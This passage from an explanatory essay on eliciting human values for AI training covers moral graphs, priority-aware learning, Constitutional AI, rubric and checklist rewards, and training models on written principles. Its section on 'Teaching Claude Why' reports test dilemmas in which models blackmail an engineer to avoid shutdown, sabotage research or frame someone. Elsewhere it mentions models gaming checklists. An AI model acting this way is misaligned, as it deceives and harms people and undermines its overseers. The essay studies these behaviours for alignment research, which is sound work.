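Leadership moves from fourth place to third, and cooperation drops from second to fourth.

To test the method, two evaluators read people's choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combination of choices and motives matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Motives alone did about as well as the combination. This evidence is weakened by the evaluators' low agreement, on only 45% of the comparisons they both made, and by their having read the same explanations that the method used. Choices alone were also likely to do poorly, because the table linked cost-effectiveness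 to every policy and so put it first for everyone. The participants never said whether the rankings were right.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people about their values directly. They combine the answers into a "moral graph", which maps which values people consider wiser than others in which situations. They build it in four steps.

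Each participant first picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: the Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a 10-year-old who won't do his homework, or a question about the weapons that the January 6 rioters carried. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its response. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule. The chatbot can then ask what good the rule protects, when the person has lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.

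The chatbot next turns the answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and the person's attentional policy (what they attend to when choosing). The participant can edit the card until satisfied. In the study, 97% of participants ended up with a card. The cards can distinguish values that share a name. Three sample cards describe kinds of honesty, but in one the person attends to the limits of the evidence, in another to how the listener might misread the words, and in the third to whether the words feel true to the speaker. Depending on which card it followed, an assistant might reply differently to the grandson about his poem.

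In the third step, GPT-4 looks for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on the other, then writes a story about someone who moves from the old value to the new one in a stated context, such as advising a person in distress. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the character had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. For the garden poem, someone with the old value might attend to whether a reply will hurt the writer, and someone with the new one to whether the writer can still use the criticism.

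Finally, the method combines the judgements in a graph. When most participants agree that one value is wiser than another, the method adds an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, labelled with the context. PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages, then ranks the values in each context. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly. So if some people judge B wiser than A and others judge C wiser than B, both groups' judgements help raise C's rank.

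Klingefjord and colleagues tested this with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. The same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise.

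Participants were also about as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%), which suggests that the cards apply beyond the cases that produced them. On abortion, women with relevant experience expressed one value most often. As more judgements came in, that value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers hoped to see this pattern, but the result covers only one value.

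The graph contained just one small cycle, a path of arrows that leads back to its start. This is weak evidence that people agree about wisdom, because 100 arrows leave nearly all of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values unconnected, and GPT-4 chose which pairs to propose.

To train a model, developers could look up the graph's top value for the current context and have people or another model rate how well each response follows it. Klingefjord and colleagues left this training for later work, so their study shows that people can answer such questions but did not test whether a model learns more from the answers.

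### Pairs or isolation

The moral graph is still built from pairwise judgements, since each arrow records that people found one value wiser than another. But the participants compare stated values instead of whole responses, they know the context, and the story gives them a reason to consider. This suggests that ordinary comparison data is weak mostly because the comparisons are isolated, rather than because they are pairwise.

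Other results support this. Pitis and colleagues' reward model also learned from pairs, and it judged much better once it had the context. In Flanigan and Si's example of dividing two goods, comparing whole rules can reveal how much someone cares about equality, but comparing single allocations cannot. Pairwise comparisons do have faults of their own, such as hiding indecision when people are forced to choose one of the two options. The moral graph avoids this by accepting "not sure" as an answer.

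A card can also describe a value that applies across many cases, such as giving everyone the same honest assessment, but a model that sees only one conversation at a time may still have trouble following it.

### Asking for priorities first

Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning, which uses both stated values and comparisons of single cases. A person first describes how a decision rule should and should not behave, and the learner turns each of these priorities into a function that scores rules. The person then makes comparisons, which the learner uses to work out how much weight each priority has.

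Suppose an annotator says that feedback on poems should be kind and honest, and gives kindness a weight of *w* and honesty a weight of 1 − *w*. In one pair, the gentle reply is kinder by 0.4 and the blunt one is more honest by 0.3. If the annotator chooses the gentle reply, then, ignoring noise,

$$0.4\,w > 0.3\,(1-w), \quad\text{so}\quad w > 0.43$$

In a second pair, the gentle reply is kinder by 0.2 and the blunt one is more honest by 0.6. If the annotator chooses the blunt reply, *w* must be below 0.75. The two answers together put *w* between 0.43 and 0.75, and the learner can choose the next pair to split that range. It can also ask the annotator to explain their choices. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the learner adds it to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers.

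A learner that knew people's priorities would avoid some of the mistakes that Flanigan and Si found. The annotator who wants Alice to have 55% of the goods slightly favours her in any question about a single good. A learner that knows about this target can calculate that it produces exactly those answers, and will not conclude that Alice should get everything. But Flanigan and Si limit the method to priorities whose weights can be learned from comparisons, which excludes equality when its effects on single cases cancel out. Developers would need to ask different questions about priorities like that.

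Turning words into a scoring function is the step most likely to fail. Flanigan and Si reply that people probably don't have exact numbers in mind, and that a rough version of someone's own priorities may be more faithful than a model that leaves some of them out. The learner could also track uncertainty about the translation and query the person again when it matters. Flanigan and Si have not tested the method with people.

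They also assume that people will mention their most important priorities most readily. The hiring experiments give some reason to doubt this, because participants who filled a single role thought less about diversity than those who filled several. People might be more likely to think of such priorities when asked how the whole rule should behave than when asked why they made a single choice.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

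All these methods depend on what people say about themselves, and people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1970s experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

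Wu found something similar with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses, then explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

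This is a serious problem for developers who collect reasons after the choice, but it also affects the choices themselves. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many probably had no strong preference. If someone will defend either response, their choice is not much better evidence of their values than their explanation. Some participants who had not noticed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so the real reason had not always disappeared.

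Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, which is roughly what priority-aware learning does. People can sometimes report such criteria well. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites research in which the weights people said they gave to attributes correlated at up to about 0.80 with the weights their choices implied, though other studies found that people were less accurate.

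A reason can also be useful even if it did not cause the choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) distinguishes reporting a perceived quality from identifying what caused the perception. An annotator who says "this reply was kinder" may be right about how it seemed without realising that its length made it seem kinder. If an annotator chose a reply only because it was on the right of the screen, a model should learn the standard that the annotator would defend, not a preference for the right-hand side. This works only if the annotator holds that standard, which developers can check by testing whether it predicts the annotator's choices in new cases.

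### What it costs to ask, and who asks

Five hundred 15-minute interviews take about 125 hours of people's time, which would be enough for 7,500 comparisons if each took a minute. It is hard to tell from these studies whether the interviews are worth more, because none of them gave the rival methods equal budgets. Peng and colleagues compared methods on the same number of pairs, although answering questions about every feature took people longer. Just and colleagues got their reasons from language models almost for free. Wang and colleagues trained on the same pairs with and without critiques, but did not count the cost of writing the critiques, which they describe as expensive.

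Developers may need fewer reasons and values than labels, however. A values card can guide replies to many prompts, while a comparison covers only one. When Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only some pairs and predicted the bonus for the rest, their reward model did about as well as with critiques for every pair. Without the predictions, giving the bonus only to pairs with critiques worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

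Having a language model conduct the interviews makes them cheaper, but the model may steer people's answers. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that even short conversations can have a lasting effect on people's moral values. For the moral graph, GPT-4 asks the questions, writes the cards, chooses which values to compare and writes stories designed to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, and suggest eventually replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' own conversations.

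In the meantime, they can point out that participants edited their own cards, and that people who began with ideological slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. But feeling well represented isn't conclusive, since Wu's participants also willingly defended choices they had never made. A stronger test would be to tell each story in reverse, so that the character moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one. If most people approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

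## Training on written principles and rubrics

Developers can gather values from many people through interviews and critiques. They can also write down the standard they want and have a language model apply it. A page of text can then guide hundreds of thousands of judgements, and anyone can read it to see what the developers intended.

A written text can state the standard behind a choice, which an isolated label omits, and sometimes the reasons for that standard. Developers have used such texts to choose between two responses or grade a single one, and have also trained models on the texts themselves.

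### Choosing between two responses by a principle

The best-known early example of training on written principles is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to produce an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Anthropic's earlier data had encouraged evasive replies instead, because crowdworkers had often rewarded them when asked to judge harmlessness.

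The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. They repeat this four times, drawing a principle at random each time, and train a new model to imitate the rewritten answers.

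In the second stage, the new model writes two responses to each prompt. Another language model, the judge, reads the conversation, one principle and both responses, then picks one of the responses. One of the principles asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probability for each response becomes the label, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

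For the garden poem, the principle might be "Choose the reply that a good writing teacher would give a beginner". Using this standard, the judge might give the gentle reply a probability of 70%, whereas an annotator records only a choice, without stating a standard.

This method still relies on pairwise labels, which the judge produces. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of the judge's comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The reward model's input doesn't include the principle the judge used, so the principle becomes hidden context. Suppose half the labels for the poem come from a principle about kindness and half from one about honesty. The judge gives the gentle reply a 90% probability under the kindness principle and 20% under the honesty principle. The average is 55%, so the fitted scores differ by only 0.2 points, even though the judge clearly favored one reply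 each time. This may have mattered little in practice, because many of the 16 principles were similar.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and not much less helpful. But the test favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, while the people who labelled the older data had simply chosen the less harmful response. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have worked just as well.

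Changing written principles takes much less work than collecting new labels, though. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistants too much, the assistants became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve.

### Grading one response against a rubric

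A principle such as "be kind" has to cover every prompt. A rubric can state what a good response to one particular prompt would contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each criterion has a weight *w*, and a judge decides whether the response meets it (*c* = 1) or not (*c* = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

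$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also included common mistakes to avoid, with a weight of 0.9. With the first three weights, rubrics for the garden poem might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight for the bereaved grandson | Weight for the poet | Gentle reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
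| Says nothing false about the poem | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests how to improve the second half | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Praises something specific | 1.0 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Points out the forced rhymes | 0.3 | 1.0 | No | Yes |

For the grandson, the gentle reply scores 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.90 and the blunt reply scores 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67. For the poet, the scores are reversed. The rubric records why the order changes, which a pair of opposite labels would not. But a rubric writer who doesn't know who is asking has to guess, as an annotator would.

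This version of training uses no pairwise labels. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, the judge scores each one, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. One experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

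| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubrics helped, but HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the training resembled the test. On multiple-choice science questions, training with rubrics still beat training on the judge's ratings without rubrics, by up to 7% in relative terms. None of these alternatives was a reward model trained on human comparisons.

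Much of a rubric's value seems to come from the information its writer had. Rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well as a judge given one. In another experiment, a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response was concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues say this is because the general list missed what particular questions required.

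### Rubrics that produce pairs

Rubrics can also generate pairwise labels. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 real user requests. To write the questions, they generated responses of varying quality and had a language model list the ways a response might fail. A judge then scored two new responses on every question, with a short program helping where it could check the answer exactly, such as whether a text contained a certain word.

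The researchers took a weighted average of each response's scores. They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one question, marked the higher-scoring response as chosen and the other as rejected, and trained a language model directly on those labels. The final records omit the checklist, so they look the same as a human annotator's. But a written standard decided each winner, and the selection favoured pairs that differed clearly on some part of that standard.

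This study compared checklists with reward models trained on preference pairs, and only checklists improved the language model on all five tests. On FollowBench, which checks whether a response obeys several explicit constraints, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with checklists. It fell to 69.5% when the preferred responses were selected using Skywork, a leading reward model.

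Skywork did better on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. It raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 36.2% to 41.5%, while checklists raised it to only 37.1%. Skywork was also much better at predicting which of two responses a benchmark's labels favoured, with 93.0% accuracy on safety questions compared with 71.4% for checklists. The safety gap is partly to be expected, because Viswanathan and colleagues did not design the checklists to replace safety training.

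In this comparison, written criteria helped most when the request itself stated what a good response needed. But a reward model trained on pairs did better on some general requests, perhaps because it had learned qualities missing from the criteria.

Later work often combines rubrics with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes research that used automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. Other researchers have used rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that still reaches the right answer, which shows that a rubric can add information about quality even when a label of "correct" is available.

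### What a list of criteria can miss

Critics of rubrics argue that a good response is more than the sum of the criteria it meets. Suppose pointing out the forced rhymes helps the grandson if the reply also offers better lines, but only upsets him if it doesn't. In the rubric above, pointing out the rhymes adds 0.1 to the score in both cases. Changing the weight doesn't help, because it would need to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

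Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics add to this difficulty because each criterion is meant to make sense in isolation, so that a judge can assess it without outside context. That makes grading easier, but whether praise is kind or patronising can depend on the sentence that follows it.

One answer is to write a criterion for the combination, such as "if the reply criticises the rhymes, it offers better lines", which works for any combination the writer thinks of. Rubrics written for each prompt also avoid part of the problem raised by holism of reasons, because they can give the same feature a high weight for one prompt and a low or negative weight for the next. Combinations that nobody anticipated remain difficult.

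It may be better to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. The judge can then take into account that praise sounds hollow, or that a criterion does not matter in a particular case. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, which they say "can be brittle". Exact weights may matter little compared with a full list of criteria. In one comparison, removing the importance labels changed the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

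An overall score gives developers a more holistic judgement, but it brings back some of the opacity that the rubric was meant to remove. If the judge considers five criteria and gives a reply 6 out of 10, developers cannot tell from the record how it combined them.

Training can also produce responses that meet the criteria without being good. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and suit the context in tone. This is close to asking the judge whether the response is good overall. A short general requirement like this can apparently keep models from gaming a long list of specific ones, though it relies on the judge's own sense of what suits the context.

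### Training on the principles and the reasons for them

In the methods described so far, a text determines the reward, but the language model being trained may never receive it as input. Developers can also train the model on the principles themselves and on examples of reasoning from them.

Anthropic now trains its main models on written principles using *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The document uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with concepts from human text. It therefore relies on what a model has already learned about thick concepts instead of defining them from scratch. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

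In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a model reasons helps it behave well in unfamiliar situations. Their main tests placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own and had a strong incentive to do wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They measured how often each model misbehaved after different kinds of training.

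The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, kept the transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas using extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still always did the right thing, but it explained why more often.

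In a third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical problem, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and asked the assistant for advice.

| Training data | Size, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
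| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though the data looked much less like the test. The resulting model also had the least overall misbehaviour in a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would wrongly think the problem had gone away.

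Most of the benefit of training on ethical advice depended on revising that advice to fit a detailed written standard. Claude drafted a scenario, revised it and answered it, then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, little better than with no training.

Another experiment used documents instead of conversations. The researchers trained a base model on generated texts about the constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, then on ordinary chat data. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained why the character acted as it did. In related experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

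### Do reasons generalise better than examples?

The fairest comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* is between two training sets that both resemble the test and both show the assistant acting correctly. Adding ethical reasoning to the responses cut misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%, which suggests that a model can learn something from reasons that it can't learn from correct actions alone. But the instructions used to add that reasoning also told the assistant to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people, so some of the improvement may come from the particular values in the responses rather than from explaining them.

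The advice and document experiments change even more variables at once, including topic, format and writing quality. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the methods work, and recommend combining explanations with demonstrations.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more cleanly, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that a text can change what a model learns from examples. They trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents changed the learner's starting odds. A document could therefore determine whether a model learned from examples of gentle feedback to spare people's feelings or to give usable criticism.

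OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI, and the two kinds led to similar scores on realistic tests of chat and independent action. The documents about misaligned AI made behaviour worse in settings that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. OpenAI describes these results as early and thinks other kinds of documents might work better. The documents, models and later training all differed from Anthropic's, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

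Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found large differences between kinds of training and did not show that training on reasons always works. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that the successes reported in May 2026 had not solved the general problem by December. The assessment is an overall one, and Lindsey does not measure how often each kind of training fails.

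Neither work compares written reasons with human pairwise labels directly. *Teaching Claude Why* mostly compares reasons with demonstrations, which show one good response and no rejected alternative. In its closest test to a direct comparison, the researchers used the reward model from RLHF to select the training transcripts. This worked even less well than having a language model select them, which the researchers attribute to the reward model being poorly calibrated for such dilemmas. The test involved one reward model used outside the conditions it was trained for, and better comparisons might have corrected the failure.

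The tests also concern serious wrongdoing. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should not blackmail an engineer, and the difficulty is getting the model to act accordingly. But thoughtful people could disagree about whether to mention the rhymes to a grandson the night before a funeral. Evidence that giving a model reasons prevents blackmail is therefore only indirect evidence that doing so teaches it tact.

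### Conflicting principles and the need to interpret them

Written principles can conflict as easily as the values behind them. "Be honest" supports mentioning the rhymes, while "be kind" may support leaving them out. Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each comparison, so the judge never had to decide which should take priority, and the training averaged over the conflict without resolving it.

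A longer text can say more about priorities. It might explain that honesty matters because people need accurate information to act on, and that kindness governs the timing and wording of criticism. A model could infer from this that it should mention the rhymes if the grandson has time to change them. A judge given all the relevant principles together could also weigh them in each case. Developers could give the same text to a context-aware reward model so that the standard is no longer hidden.

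However, no text can settle every case. Wittgenstein's pupil could misread the instruction "add 2" just as he misread the examples, and an explanation of "kind" will use other words that need interpreting. The usual reply, which also supports learning from comparisons, is that language models already interpret such words much as people do. The advantage of a text is that developers can see where the interpretation went wrong and add a sentence to correct it.

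Someone also has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs informally for research and said that a larger group of people should eventually revise them. Some principles could also come from values gathered in interviews. Without such outside input, a constitution replaces many annotators' unstated assumptions with those a few developers have written down, which are easier to inspect but not necessarily more representative.

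### A judge that learned from comparisons

The model that applies a principle or rubric may itself have learned from pairwise comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their judge, and Viswanathan and colleagues used a large Qwen chat model. Developers train such models partly on preferences, so a bias in those preferences, such as one towards longer or more cheerful responses, could affect how the judge applies the principle or rubric.

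*Constitutional AI* shows that the judge does not strictly need this training. One version used a judge that had learned only from ordinary text and a few worked examples. Another used a model trained by RLHF, which reasoned step by step before choosing. Crowdworkers found the assistants from both versions more harmless than those trained on human labels, and the two versions differed little from each other. But even the first version used an RLHF model to write and revise the first-stage answers, and human comparisons to teach helpfulness. The principles supplied the standard for harmlessness to an assistant that had gained much of its general ability from comparisons.

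The judge that reasoned step by step had another fault familiar from forced choices. Its reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so its probabilities were near 0% or 100% even for cases that were presumably close. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by keeping every probability between 40% and 60%, so that any one label supports a score gap of at most about 0.4 points. This prevented overconfidence, but it also removed most of the difference between the labels for clear cases and those for doubtful ones.

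Defenders can reply that a judge's training matters only if it stops the judge from following the text. That may sometimes happen. Some of the models that Pitis and colleagues tested largely ignored an unusual instruction, though current judges may well do better. Developers can check by changing a principle and seeing whether the verdicts change. For the garden poem, they could tell the judge that this writer has asked for every flaw, however small. If the judge still prefers the gentle reply that doesn't mention the rhymes, the preference comes from its earlier training and not from the text.
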